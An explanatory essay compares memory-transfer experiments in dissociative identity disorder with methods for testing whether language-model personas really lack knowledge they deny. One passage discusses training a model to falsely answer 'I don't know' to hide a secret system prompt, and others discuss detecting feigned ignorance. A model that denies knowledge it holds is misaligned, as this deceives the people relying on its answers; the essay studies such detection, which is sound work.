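# Memory sharing between identities: amnesia tests in dissociative identity disorder and denied knowledge in language model personas

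## What would show that an identity or a persona does not know something?

Dissociative identity disorder (DID), formerly multiple personality disorder, is a psychiatric diagnosis for people who show two or more alternating personality states and have gaps in memory that ordinary forgetting does not explain. Clinicians call the states alters, self-states or identities; memory researchers mostly say identities. The diagnosis entered the DSM, the American psychiatric manual, in 1980. *Revisiting False-Positive and Imitated Dissociative Identity Disorder* cites guidelines from the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation that put its prevalence at 1 to 3% of the general population. Some psychiatrists trace the disorder to severe childhood trauma, others to suggestion, role-playing and its portrayal by films and therapists.

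Patients with DID often report that one identity cannot remember what another learned or experienced. Researchers call this inter-identity amnesia and have tested it in the laboratory since the 1980s. Many of their results suggest that memories do transfer between identities despite these reports.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, raise a somewhat similar problem. A model can write the lines of a character who has never heard of a certain product, while information about that product still affects what the character says. In both cases, there is some doubt about what explains the "I don't know." How much a test can settle depends on what "not knowing" means, and the diagnostic manuals differ somewhat on that.

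### The amnesia criterion

The current DSM criteria, reprinted in Macmillan's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Dissociative Identity Disorder*, require both a disruption of identity with two or more distinct personality states and recurrent gaps in the recall of everyday events, important personal information or traumatic events. *Dissociative Identity Disorder*, a clinical manual entry by Spiegel (2025), describes the gaps more strongly, as an inability to recall such things. ICD-10, an older international classification, had a still stronger description, in which each personality "has its own memories, preferences, and behavior patterns".

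Taken literally, the three wordings make different claims, though on a quick reading they seem to describe the same patient. A gap in recall is something an observer can record. An inability to recall is an explanation of that gap, and a separate set of memories for each personality would be a fact about how the mind stores memories. Researchers disagree about which of these the criterion should assert.

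*Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two-way from one-way amnesia. In two-way amnesia, neither identity reports access to the other's memories. In one-way amnesia, only one identity reports access, so identity A may describe what B did last Tuesday while B reports no memory of what A did. An experimenter has to know which pattern a patient reports, because finding B's memories in A is unsurprising if A already claims to have them. Marsh and colleagues admitted only patients who reported two-way amnesia and could switch between the two identities on request.

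### Weights, context and personas

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network's output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers set these numbers. In pre-training, they adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. In post-training, they adjust the weights further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, to favour helpful and accurate replies.

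A model's stored knowledge is the facts its weights come to hold as a by-product of prediction. A network that reliably continues "The capital of Peru is" correctly must hold the fact in some form, though nobody can look it up there as an entry. Information can also be in the context, the text the network receives for its current reply, which includes the operator's instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far, and any documents the user has pasted in. The difference matters for testing because an experimenter can delete a sentence from the context and be certain it is gone, but has no equally simple way to remove a fact from the weights.

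A persona is a character that a model speaks as because someone prompted or trained it to. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the persona to a character in a story. On their account, the polite helper that most people meet in a chatbot is one such character, which they call the Assistant. They print a short story that a Claude model completed from its opening words. In it, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. Her ignorance is part of the plot, but the text also states the fact she doesn't know, and a sensible continuation has to draw on that fact because David goes on to write her a lukewarm reference.

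*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) says that researchers use the word persona loosely, and defines it as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the pattern of behaviour a model shows from the system prompt that elicits it. Neither definition mentions a store of facts belonging to the persona. Changing the system prompt changes the character but not the model's weights. So when a prompt describes a character who has never heard of Peru, her lines still come from the same network that can name Peru's capital.

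### Three claims inside "does not know"

Suppose identity A listens to a story about feeding ducks in a park, and identity B later tells the experimenter that she never heard it. Her statement could be true because the story is not stored, either because A wasn't paying attention, because the memory has faded, or because B has a separate memory that the story never entered, as ICD-10 read literally implies. The story could also be stored but impossible for B to recall, however hard she tries. Or B may remember the story and not report it.

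That last case doesn't have to involve lying. Marsh and colleagues point out that a person might retrieve a memory and fail to acknowledge it as hers. B could have a picture of ducks in her head, think it belongs to A, and sincerely answer that she has no such memory.

Language models can store a fact and still fail to produce it, even when no persona is involved. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers first gave each model the original passage, cut off just before a name or date, and checked whether it could supply the missing answer, with or without a direct question at the end. If it could, they counted the fact as held. They then asked for the fact without the passage, in different phrasings and from both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first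 gig at the Boardwalk club. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, held 95 to 98% of the facts, but when they had to answer at once without the passage, they failed on roughly a quarter to a third of them. Writing out intermediate reasoning first let the models recover 40 to 65% of the facts that they held but had not produced directly.

An outright wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a fact. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion on different grounds. The correct answer may be among the model's improbable outputs, where it almost never appears if the program always picks the most likely token. Further training can make it the usual answer without teaching the model anything new. When a persona gets a question wrong, the network might have got it wrong under any persona.

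### Why asking does not settle it

B says "I don't remember" whether the memory isn't stored, she cannot reach it, or she reaches it and disowns it. Her manner doesn't help much in telling these cases apart either. In the Marsh experiments, a researcher rated how far each participant appeared to have amnesia between identities, without knowing which participants were patients and which were actors playing patients. Her ratings of the two groups did not differ reliably, although in the second experiment she rated the actors as more likely to be feigning their symptoms overall.

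With a persona the difficulty is worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, call it circular to ask a persona what it knows, because the answer comes out of the very simulation under examination. A network that follows the instruction "you have never heard of this" will follow it when the question is "have you heard of this?" Developers can also train the wording of a denial without touching the information. Marks and colleagues discuss a model whose operator wants its system prompt kept secret. One could train it to answer in the style of "I don't know" or in the style of "I can't say". Both keep the secret and only the second is true. (They prefer the second, since they expect that training on the first would push the Assistant towards being a character who lies.)

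### Five kinds of test

Psychologists avoid relying on self-report by giving people tests. These tests differ in how much the person has to search their memory and how much the person can control the result.

In free recall, the experimenter gives as few cues as possible. Marsh and colleagues played each participant a story of fourteen sentences, waited about 45 minutes, and asked for all the details. If participants offered only one story, the researchers gave hints, asking whether they had heard any others and whether they remembered anything about being in a park or feeding ducks. A correct detail that nobody could have guessed shows that the participant can retrieve the memory. Failing to mention a detail shows very little, because the person may still be able to recall it. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012) make this objection to earlier case studies in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical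 Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*.

A recognition test removes most of the need to search memory. The experimenter shows old items mixed with new ones, and the person says which are which. Marsh and colleagues used sentences that differed in a detail, so that walking up to the duck pond was old and walking up to the pet store was new. If someone recalls nothing but picks out the old sentences, they stored the story but had trouble retrieving it. Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference between recall and recognition in language models. Nearly all the models did worse on questions that started from the less familiar part of a fact (which band played first at the Boardwalk?) than on direct questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could choose it from a list. A recognition test still depends on the person being willing to say that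 they recognize an item.

Interference tests look for signs of memory without asking about the critical material. One identity learns a list of words. After a switch, the other identity learns a second list, with different words from the same categories, and tries to recall it. If she includes words from the first list, that suggests she has some memory of it. She has no obvious reason to guard against these intrusions, because she sees the task as doing well on her own list. Some intrusions will happen by chance, since anyone trying to remember a list of fruits may say "apple".

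Priming is the effect of an earlier encounter with something on how a person later processes it. Huntjens and colleagues describe an experiment in which one identity learned to associate neutral words with something pleasant or unpleasant. The experimenters then briefly showed those words to a second identity during another task and measured whether the words still had the same associations for her. The test doesn't require the second identity to say whether she has seen a word before.

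The concealed information test is a recognition test that measures reaction times. The person first memorises a few target words. She then sees words one at a time and, as fast as she can, presses "yes" for the targets and "no" for everything else. Some of the "no" words are details from the other identity's life, such as a sister's name or a favourite food. If she recognises one, she presumably has to override an urge to press "yes", so she responds slightly more slowly than she does to an irrelevant word. If she doesn't recognise it, there should be no delay. Huntjens and colleagues, whose 2012 study found signs of transfer between identities, also included details that the tested identity accepted as her own, as a benchmark. They needed one because the other identity's details could fail to cause a delay either when the amnesia is genuine or when the test is too insensitive to detect recognition.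 The lack of a delay is meaningful evidence of amnesia only if the acknowledged details do slow her down.

A weakness of priming and reaction-time tests is that they can show a memory's influence without showing that the person could recall it if she tried. Early work on DID seemed to find this pattern, with deliberate remembering impaired between identities and indirect effects intact. A priming effect alone is evidence that the information was stored, but the identity may still be unable to reach it.

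### What the comparison groups are for

A patient's score is hard to interpret without knowing how other people score on the same test. Marsh and colleagues' study, which used three comparison groups, is a good model for making this comparison.

The never-exposed controls heard only one of the two stories, and the experimenters then tested them on both. Their answers about the story they had not heard show how people score on this test without knowing the material, including what they get right by luck or by inferring answers from the questions. That score can be above zero. In the second experiment, participants did small tasks, such as tracing a dog and filling cups, instead of hearing stories. People who had never done the second set of tasks still scored a little above zero when asked to recognise them. The interviewers had already asked some of them whether they remembered filling cups,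 which may have given them a hint, though similar hints in the first experiment produced no such rise. Without this control group, a researcher could easily have attributed the same small excess in a patient to memory transfer.

Fully informed controls heard both stories and had no reason to hide either. If they also fail the memory test, the material was too dull or the delay too long, and a patient's failure is not evidence about what an identity knows. In the first experiment, they recognised 88% of the sentences from the second story, so the material was memorable enough.

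Studies include feigning controls, called simulators in the papers, because patients might be acting. Marsh and colleagues recruited actors, showed them a short film about DID, had them invent two identities and gave them a week or two to practise, with a $50 voucher for the most convincing performer. If patients produce a pattern that the actors do not, the patients are probably not doing what these actors did. This is limited evidence against pretending in general, because a week or two of rehearsal differs from years of living with a diagnosis, and other pretenders might pretend differently. When patients and actors score alike, the result doesn't show whether the patients are pretending, because different causes can produce the same score.

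### Sensitivity and bias

Recognition scores need a correction before anyone can compare groups. A person who says "yes" to every sentence will recognise all the old ones. To deal with this, researchers count two things: the hit rate H, which is the share of old items she calls old, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of new items she calls old. From these they compute sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), and bias, written c:

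d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.05) is about −1.64 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z, so researchers adjust them slightly towards 0.5. Sensitivity is zero when a person says "yes" equally often to old and new items, and it rises as she gets better at telling them apart. A positive c means she tends to say "no". Marsh and colleagues print the bias formula with an extra division by two, which is evidently a mistake, since the values they report fit the version above.

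In an invented example, identity B sees 20 sentences from a story that only identity A heard, mixed with 20 new ones. She says "yes" to one of the new sentences, so F = 0.05. She could respond to the 20 old ones in several ways.

| Old sentences B accepts | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 7 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |

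In the middle row, B accepted old sentences seven times as often as new ones. This suggests that she had some information about the story, though far less than in the bottom row, where the result is roughly what one would expect of somebody who had heard it. B might well cite her 7 out of 20 as proof of amnesia, since it would be a clear fail in a school exam, but that score leaves out her answers to the new sentences. If she had also accepted seven of those, her hit rate would still have been 0.35, but her d′ would have been zero.

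A d′ of zero can mean that someone doesn't know the material or that they are hiding their knowledge of it. In the first Marsh experiment, controls who had never been exposed to the second story averaged 0.00 on it, while actors who had heard it and were hiding it averaged −0.02. Both groups had a bias score of 1.55. Answering "no" to everything imitates ignorance well enough that hits and false alarms cannot separate the two groups.

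### Scoring below chance

A test with two possible answers per question can catch some people who hide what they know. One answer is right and the other is wrong, and the person has to pick one, so she can't just say "no". This is stricter than the yes/no test that Marsh and colleagues call "forced choice". A person who knows nothing should get about half the questions right by guessing, or around 10 out of 20.

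Now suppose she gets 4 of the 20 questions right. Someone guessing would score 4 or lower only about 0.6% of the time (6,196 of the 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers). She almost certainly had some way of telling which answers were right and avoided them, so her score is better evidence of knowledge than a middling score would be. It counts against both "not stored" and "cannot reach", but it doesn't show why she avoided the right answers.

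A score near chance doesn't show that someone lacks the knowledge. On a test of 20 two-choice questions, someone feigning ignorance who knows that a very low score would expose them can aim for 10 and look like a guesser. A very low score doesn't prove knowledge either, because about one in 200 people who know nothing will score 4 or less by chance.

A model's bias towards one answer can also distort its score. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, correctly worked out that it does but then answered "No", apparently because it leans strongly towards "No" on simple arithmetic questions. A model with that habit will score far below chance on a list of true statements, even though it is hiding nothing. Making each kind of answer correct equally often solves this problem. Calderon and colleagues did so in their multiple-choice questions by shuffling the options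 so that the right answer appeared in each position the same number of times. The 0.6% figure also assumes 20 separate questions. Twenty runs of one question are not a substitute, because a model's answers to the same item tend to agree. Lee and colleagues make this point about their own data and treat the item, not the run, as the unit of evidence.

### The same logic applied to a model

For information in the context, a never-exposed control is easy to create: the experimenter runs the model again without the sentence in question. Stored knowledge is harder to control for, since no one can produce a copy of a finished commercial model that skipped one fact in training. Lee and colleagues instead pair each obscure real item with an invented one that looks and sounds similar but that the network should have no knowledge of, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. They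 tell a persona that it has never heard of the real item, then have it rate both. Guesses from the sound of the name, assumptions about supplements in general and a habit of giving middling scores should affect the two ratings equally, so a consistent gap between them points to stored knowledge. Lee and colleagues do find such gaps. They also include an expert persona that is allowed to use the network's stored knowledge, which serves as the fully informed group.

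This comparison depends on the twin being a fair match. Lee and colleagues discarded every invented name that any of their models claimed to recognise, but a claim of non-recognition is itself a self-report, and they concede that it cannot establish that a string never existed. Some of the invented names also seem to have kept positive or negative associations from the items they imitated. With no persona, the models rated twins of well-regarded items about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale than twins of badly regarded ones. Twins therefore give a decent approximation of ignorance, whereas people who never heard the story are actually ignorant of it.

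The feigning control is the hardest to apply to language model personas. An actor hiding a story differs from a person who never heard it, and the experimenter knows who heard it. A persona "who has never heard of psyllium husk" exists because somebody instructed the network to write her that way. Instructing it to write a character who only pretends not to have heard of psyllium husk changes the plot, but the network has the same stored facts in both cases.

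*On the Tip of the Tongue (2026)* describes a test to distinguish an answer that a model has not stored from one it has stored but cannot retrieve. The test supplies only the first token of the correct answer and leaves the model to produce the rest. Because any hint might lead to a lucky guess, the test also tries first tokens from wrong answers of the same type that were about equally probable beforehand.

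Researchers use probes to look for information that never reached the model's output. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one thing, such as whether a statement is true, from the network's internal activity while it processes text. *On the Tip of the Tongue* reviews several studies in which probes recovered the right answer although the model had given a wrong one. Like the concealed information test, this method bypasses the report. However, Calderon and colleagues regard it as unsettled how reliably such internal methods capture whether a model has stored a fact, and they chose to work from behaviour alone. A classifier can pick up something that merely correlates with the fact. Even an accurate reading shows only that the information was present, not that it affected what the persona said. To test for that effect, researchers have to alter the internal activity and see whether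 the answer changes.

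## Does new learning pass between patients' identities?

Most experiments on inter-identity amnesia have used material that the researchers supplied, such as names of vegetables, fragments of pictures or drawings of impossible objects. The researchers then know exactly what an identity has learned and when, whereas nobody has a comparable record of a patient's childhood. One identity studies the material, the patient switches, and the researchers test another identity who reports no memory of what happened before the switch.

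### The early experiments

The first results seemed to fit a distinction that memory researchers already used for people with brain damage. Explicit memory is deliberate, conscious remembering, such as trying to recall a list. Implicit memory is the influence of past experience on someone who isn't trying to remember, and researchers often measure it through priming. People with amnesia from brain damage usually show normal priming from material they cannot recall. Elzinga, Phaf and colleagues (2003), in *Directed Forgetting Between, But Not Within, Dissociative Personality States*, describe a similar pattern in the small studies of DID that began with a single patient, whom Ludwig and colleagues tested in 1972. When researchers asked one identity directly for material another had learned, she generally reported little or nothing, but indirect tests gave more signs of transfer.

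The indirect tests gave mixed results, though. Nissen and colleagues (1988) gave one patient incomplete words. The second identity benefited from what the first had seen when only one word would fit, as with a–a–in for "assassin", but not when she had only the opening letters and ten or more words would fit. Eich, Macaulay and colleagues (1997), in *Memory, Amnesia, and Dissociative Identity Disorder*, found a similar split in nine patients. Having seen a word helped a patient to complete its opening letters only if the same identity did both, but having seen a picture helped her to identify a fragment of it equally well after a switch. Both groups suggested that identities might interpret words differently or favour different answers, which would matter less when a task allowed few possible answers.

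Huntjens (2003) criticizes this early work in *Apparent Amnesia*, a Utrecht doctoral thesis that contains several of the experiments below. One objection is that the samples were very small. Nissen's group tested one patient, and Peters and colleagues (1998) tested four. Another single-patient study tested two identities who did not claim amnesia for each other. Huntjens also considers the recall tests weak. Eich's and Peters's groups told the second identity that another identity had learned some words, then asked her to remember them. She reported almost none, and the researchers took this as evidence of amnesia. Huntjens argues that such a test only records the patient's own account of her memory, and she had already told the researchers that she had amnesia.

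Most of the early studies also lacked a control group feigning the disorder, but Silberman and colleagues (1985) compared nine patients with such a group. They used two word lists that could interfere with each other and found that the two groups performed much alike overall. But they waited until participants had learned both lists before testing either, so they couldn't tell how much each list had interfered with the other. In one condition, they also read the material to patients twice and to controls only once.

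The early pattern, which Elzinga and colleagues also report, has a simpler explanation. Anyone can withhold an answer on a recall test, but it is much harder to keep from recognising a picture faster after seeing it before. So the tests that suggested amnesia may have differed from the others in how much control they gave the patient, rather than in the kind of memory they measured. Allen and Movius (2000) used a concealed information test that recorded the brain's electrical responses, which are hard to control. Huntjens and colleagues (2012) count the result as transfer of neutral material. A difference in control explains this result at least as well as a difference in the kind of memory tested.

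To separate the two explanations, researchers needed explicit memory tests that were hard to fake and a group of people who tried to fake them.

### Two word lists and a week's delay

Huntjens and four colleagues recruited 31 women with DID through therapists in the Netherlands and Belgium. They also recruited 25 ordinary controls and 25 feigning controls, and gave the feigning group a week to practise switching to an invented identity. Each patient chose two identities to take part, one of which reported complete amnesia for what the other did during the experiment.

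Identity 1 saw list A, which had eight vegetables, eight animals and eight flowers, on a screen, one word every few seconds. She then recalled as many words as she could, and went through the list and the recall test twice more. After a switch, which never took longer than two minutes, the researchers asked identity 2 what she knew about the first part. Eight patients reported knowing something, and the researchers analysed them separately. The researchers left out two more patients because of emotional problems unrelated to the study. The remaining 21 reported knowing nothing.

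Identity 2 then learned list B in the same way. The list had eight new vegetables, eight new animals and eight pieces of furniture. The design relies on proactive interference, in which earlier learning makes similar new learning harder. Somebody who has just memorised eight animals has more trouble learning another eight, but should have no extra trouble with furniture because list A contained no furniture. If list A is unavailable to identity 2, she should find the new animals and vegetables as easy to learn as the furniture.

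On the first attempt at each list, patients' average recall score for the two shared categories fell from 3.90 on list A to 2.93 on list B, while their score for the category that changed went from 3.82 to 3.95. Ordinary controls went from 4.64 to 4.18 on the shared categories and from 4.84 to 5.76 on the changed category. Feigning controls showed the same general pattern. Patients recalled fewer words overall, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in the size of the effect.

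The intrusions are weaker evidence because there were so few that they could include some lucky guesses. While recalling list B, patients produced an average of 0.57 words from list A over all three attempts, compared with 0.80 for controls and 1.04 for feigning controls. These differences were not reliable. No group learned list B without first seeing list A. Such a group would have shown how often people name the missing animals by chance, and whether furniture was simply the easiest category on list B. The furniture explanation is less likely because the researchers had matched the lists for word length and frequency and found them about equally hard in a pilot study.

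A week later, identity 2 took a recognition test that nobody had told her to expect. (Later accounts sometimes mention a two-hour delay, which belongs to a version with emotional words.) She saw all 48 old words mixed with 48 new ones from the same categories. This is how often each group called the words old:

| Words on the test | Patients | Ordinary controls | Feigning controls |
|---|---|---|---|
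| List A, learned before the switch | 50% | 91% | 69% |
| List B, learned after the switch | 65% | 94% | 80% |
| New words | 14% | 22% | 18% |

(Ordinary controls did not switch and had a two-minute break instead.)

The comparison between the first and last rows matters most. Patients accepted half the words that only identity 1 had seen, and about one in seven of the words that nobody had seen. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of about 1.1 for list A and 1.5 for list B. If list A had been completely inaccessible to identity 2, its d′ should have been near zero. The researchers asked identity 2 directly whether she had seen each word, so this test measures explicit memory, unlike priming.

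Like controls, patients showed no reliable extra loss for list A. But they were worse overall at telling old words from new ones, with a d′ of 1.45 compared with 2.40 for controls, and were more reluctant to call any word old. Huntjens suggests that depression, anxiety or medication could have lowered their scores, but the team had no information on these for its sample.

Patients also responded much like controls on two further measures. The researchers told identity 2 that another identity had seen a list A, then showed her the words she had accepted and asked which list each came from. This should have been easy if she remembered only her own list. Patients assigned 63% of the words correctly, controls 66% and feigning controls 64%. Both patients and feigning controls tended to place words from list A on their own list B. Participants also said whether they remembered seeing each word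 or just found it familiar. All groups gave fewer "remember" answers for list A than for list B, and this pattern did not differ reliably between them.

Feigning controls accepted 69% of the list A words, even though the researchers had told them to pretend to know nothing about that list. On a yes/no test, they could have said "no" to all of those words, as the actors in Marsh and colleagues' story experiment effectively did. The results on which list a word came from suggest that, after a week, the feigning controls often could not tell the lists apart, so they could not deny list A without also denying words that their invented identity was supposed to know. The actors did not have this difficulty because the two stories were distinct.

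Huntjens calls the tasks malingering-proof. That is fair for the interference effect but slightly overstated for the recognition test, because controls who feigned amnesia accepted fewer list A words than ordinary controls. Huntjens attributes their lower scores to the effort of playing a part while doing a memory test. Whatever the reason, they still did not look completely amnesic, so, as Huntjens says, the study cannot show whether patients were feigning.

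### Priming under time pressure

The same patients and controls also took three priming tests, which Huntjens and colleagues had published in 2002. The tests directly addressed the earlier suggestion that transfer fails when identities have to interpret the material or choose among several answers. The number of patients analysed ranged from 22 to 26, after the researchers excluded those who reported some knowledge of the first phase and a few with unusable data.

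In one test, identity 1 studied drawings of unfamiliar objects, some of which could not exist in three dimensions, and showed with her hands how she would divide each into equal halves. A week later, identity 2 saw old and new drawings for a tenth of a second each and judged whether each object was possible. Patients correctly judged 75% of the possible objects that identity 1 had studied and 64% of the new ones. Controls scored 85% and 65%. Patients gained less from the earlier study than controls did, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

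Another test required people to think about meaning. Identity 1 read the names of objects and decided whether each was larger than a television set. Identity 2 then decided whether objects were taller than they were wide. Patients took 1,346 milliseconds on average for words that identity 1 had read and 1,471 for new words, a difference of 125 milliseconds. The difference for controls was 101 milliseconds. When the second question was instead whether the object was man-made, neither patients nor controls answered faster for words read earlier. This suggests that priming depended on identity 1 having thought about a similar property of the object, in this case its size or shape. Priming occurred between identities even though the task left room for each to interpret the words in her own way.

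The results were less clear on the task where Nissen's and Eich's groups had found no transfer. Identity 1 saw words and counted the letters that had a stick or a tail, such as b or g. Identity 2 then saw the first three letters of words and completed each with the first word that came to mind. When only one word would fit, patients completed 67% of the words that identity 1 had seen and 52% of the others, which is good evidence of priming. When ten or more words would fit, they produced the one that identity 1 had seen 18% of the time. The researchers compared this with a chance rate of 10% and counted it as transfer.

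That chance rate is assumed from the number of possible answers. Some words come to mind more readily than others, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Controls produced the studied word 26% of the time, and the difference from patients narrowly missed statistical significance. Patients were also no faster with these beginnings when they had seen a matching word (1,304 milliseconds, against 1,286 for the rest), while controls were about 90 milliseconds faster. This group difference in speed was not significant either. These differences are too uncertain to be evidence of a barrier, but of the results that support transfer, this is the weakest.

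Huntjens suggests why the earlier studies found different results. Peters's group had told the second identity to complete word beginnings with words that another identity had learned, and Eich's group had asked the second identity to recall those words immediately before the task. Patients may have treated the task as another test of whether they remembered, and answered accordingly. The 2002 instructions did not mention the first phase. The larger sample and the measurement of response times may also have helped detect an effect, since small effects can appear in speed but not in accuracy.

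Feigning controls knew what the tests were for. For the size and shape questions, the researchers told them not to respond faster to words they had already seen. They still showed priming. Some said afterwards that they had recognised items but had no time to act on it.

### Emotional words and learned associations

If amnesia in DID protects a person from painful memories, there is no reason to expect it for neutral material such as animals, furniture and vegetables, so tests that use such material could miss it. Ludwig's and Silberman's groups had already suggested that they would have found complete amnesia if they had used emotional material.

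Huntjens, Peters and colleagues repeated the two-list procedure with neutral, positive and negative words in *Memory transfer for emotionally valenced words between identities in dissociative identity disorder* (2007). They tested 22 patients, 25 ordinary controls and 25 feigning controls. One identity saw list A, and another, who claimed total amnesia for it, saw list B. Memory passed between identities even for the negative words, according to the 2012 paper by Huntjens and colleagues. That paper also describes a version with trauma-related words and a surprise recognition test after two hours, in which the second identity both recalled and recognised words from list A.

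In a 2005 experiment, neutral words took on pleasant or unpleasant associations for one identity through training. Such a word usually speeds up a person's judgement of the next item if both are pleasant or both are unpleasant, and slows it down if they differ. The words had this effect on the second identity too, so she had acquired the associations even though she reported no memory of the training. Like other priming effects, this is evidence only about implicit memory.

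Most of these studies came from one Dutch group, so an independent replication is valuable. Kong, Allen and Glisky (2008) tested different patients and changed the sensory mode between learning and test, for example from hearing to reading, to weaken implicit memory. Somebody who has recently read a word may find it easier to read again, and may mistake that ease for recognition, but hearing a word makes it much less easy to read later than reading it does. According to Huntjens and colleagues, the results again showed transfer. That makes it harder to explain the recognition scores as a by-product of priming.

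### Selective forgetting after a switch

The best evidence for some loss between identities comes from Elzinga and colleagues. They used a directed-forgetting task, in which people see words one at a time, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it. Healthy people later recall more of the words they were told to remember. In earlier work, the same group had found that patients with DID did not show this effect for sexual words and recalled the ones they were told to forget especially well. They wondered whether patients could forget selectively only by switching identities.

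Twelve patients saw 96 words while in one identity. Half the words were neutral ("balcony", "bread") and half were threatening or sexual ("perpetrator", "trauma"). Each word was followed by a row of Rs, meaning remember, or Fs, meaning forget. The patients then switched to an identity who denied remembering any of this. In that identity, they identified briefly flashed words, then fragments of pictures, and finally completed the beginnings of words, using words from the first phase if they could and otherwise whatever came to mind. They then switched back and took parallel versions of the same tests.

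When completing word beginnings, patients produced 30.5% of the target words in the identity that had studied them and 15.6% in the other. This difference is large and statistically reliable, and it is evidence against the view that switching identities has no effect on memory. But 15.6% is still above the roughly 5% produced by an earlier sample of people without trauma who had not studied the words, so the result falls short of complete amnesia.

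Priming was about as strong after the switch as before it. With the briefly flashed words, patients identified old words 13.4 percentage points more often than new ones in the original identity and 16.8 points more often in the other. Priming from the pictures was weaker after the switch, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The study therefore reproduced the early pattern of reduced deliberate remembering and intact implicit memory.

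The directed-forgetting result is shakier than the paper's title suggests. Patients recalled about as many forget-words as remember-words in the original identity. They recalled fewer forget-words than remember-words in the other identity, but the difference missed the conventional .05 cut-off for significance (p = .072). More importantly, the test of whether the effect differed between identities was not significant, so the study doesn't establish that it did.

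The second identity denied any memory of the words and the instructions, but Elzinga and colleagues point out that, if the effect is real, she would have needed some access to which instruction went with which word in order to forget selectively. They suggest that patients inhibit some memories during retrieval, and they regard this as evidence against strictly separate memory stores. They also found no sign that switching kept out threatening material. In both identities, patients tended to recall slightly more emotional words than neutral ones.

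The difference between 30.5% and 15.6% has several possible causes. The researchers always tested the amnesic identity first, so by the time patients took the test in the original identity, they had practised the task but had also had longer to forget the words, which would have the opposite effect. The study had no controls. Patients had to complete every word beginning, so they couldn't feign amnesia by leaving blanks, but someone who remembered "balcony" could still feign it by writing "balance". Elzinga and colleagues accept that their results fit either a real effect of switching identities on explicit memory or patients holding back answers as part of a role, perhaps unknowingly.

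### A pattern that feigning controls could copy

One of Huntjens's own experiments shows why the missing control group matters. It used a serial reaction time task to test procedural memory, the kind involved in skills, in 31 patients, 25 ordinary controls and 25 feigning controls. In such tasks, a mark appears at one of several places on a screen, and people press the matching key as fast as they can. The places follow a repeating sequence, and people get faster as they learn it, often without noticing it.

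The patients' second identities appeared not to benefit from the first identities' practice, as would be expected with amnesia. But the feigning controls produced the same pattern, so the data could not show whether the patients had real amnesia or were deliberately responding slowly. Without the feigning controls, the results would have seemed to be objective evidence of a barrier between identities, even in implicit memory.

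Feigning may be easier here than on the priming tests, because a person may be able to hide a practised skill just by being slow in general. To hide priming, they would have to slow down only for the old items, which appear among new ones in an unpredictable order. So a test that researchers classify as implicit may still be open to feigning.

Huntjens concludes in the thesis that patients' results indicated transfer rather than amnesia. That holds for most of the experiments, but the results of this one did resemble amnesia, and they support neither side. Elzinga's study and most of the early ones should be read the same way, because nobody checked whether a person trying to seem amnesic would have scored the same.

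### How much of a barrier could remain

The studies with feigning controls are good evidence against complete amnesia for word lists, but much weaker evidence against partial loss. In the 2003 recognition test, patients accepted 15 percentage points fewer words from list A than from list B, while ordinary controls accepted only 3 points fewer. The difference between the groups was not reliable, but the researchers estimated that they had only a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Ordinary controls also scored close to perfect on both lists, which left little room for a gap to appear. The test could therefore have missed a modest barrier. However, feigning controls showed a gap of 11 points, so even a real difference between patients and ordinary controls would not have been specific to DID.

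Ordinary effects of context on memory could also produce a partial loss, without separate memories. Huntjens describes an experiment by Godden and Baddeley (1975), in which divers learned words on shore or under water and recalled them better in the place where they had learned them. Mood, alcohol and other drugs can have similar effects. The loss is largest in free recall and shrinks when people get more cues, as they do in a recognition test. If a patient's identities differ in mood, some of what one learns should be harder for another to recall. This could explain part of the drop that Elzinga and colleagues found, and why the recognition test showed no clear drop.

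The Dutch studies also included only patients who could switch on request and stay in one identity throughout a task. Eight of the 57 therapists who had patients with DID told Huntjens that theirs could not switch on request, and another 17 found theirs unwilling to take part. Participants had been diagnosed for over four years on average. Their identities may have had more contact with each other than those of someone who has just begun treatment, although the 21 patients in the main analysis reported no such contact during the experiment. Elzinga and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have no independent way to confirm that a patient has switched.

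Using emotional words only partly answers the objection about painful memories, because the word-list experiments did not test whether patients could recall their own experiences. Elzinga and colleagues ask in what sense the word "perpetrator" represents a patient's own experience of abuse. A patient can read the word in one identity, recognise it an hour later in another, and still be unable in that second identity to recall anything that happened to her.

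## Do personal and traumatic memories pass between identities?

Specialists in DID regard its amnesia as mainly a problem of autobiographical memory, a person's knowledge of who she is and what has happened to her. Word lists barely test this knowledge. Huntjens and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiments, including Huntjens's own, the patients had neither supplied the words nor rated how much the words mattered to them.

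Two case studies seemed to show that identities could have separate autobiographical memories. Bryant (1995) tested a 31-year-old patient as the host (the predominant identity) and as a nine-year-old child who claimed to know about abuse that the host was unaware of. The host reported no memories of abuse, and the child reported none of the recent past. Schacter and colleagues also found signs of autobiographical amnesia in one patient.

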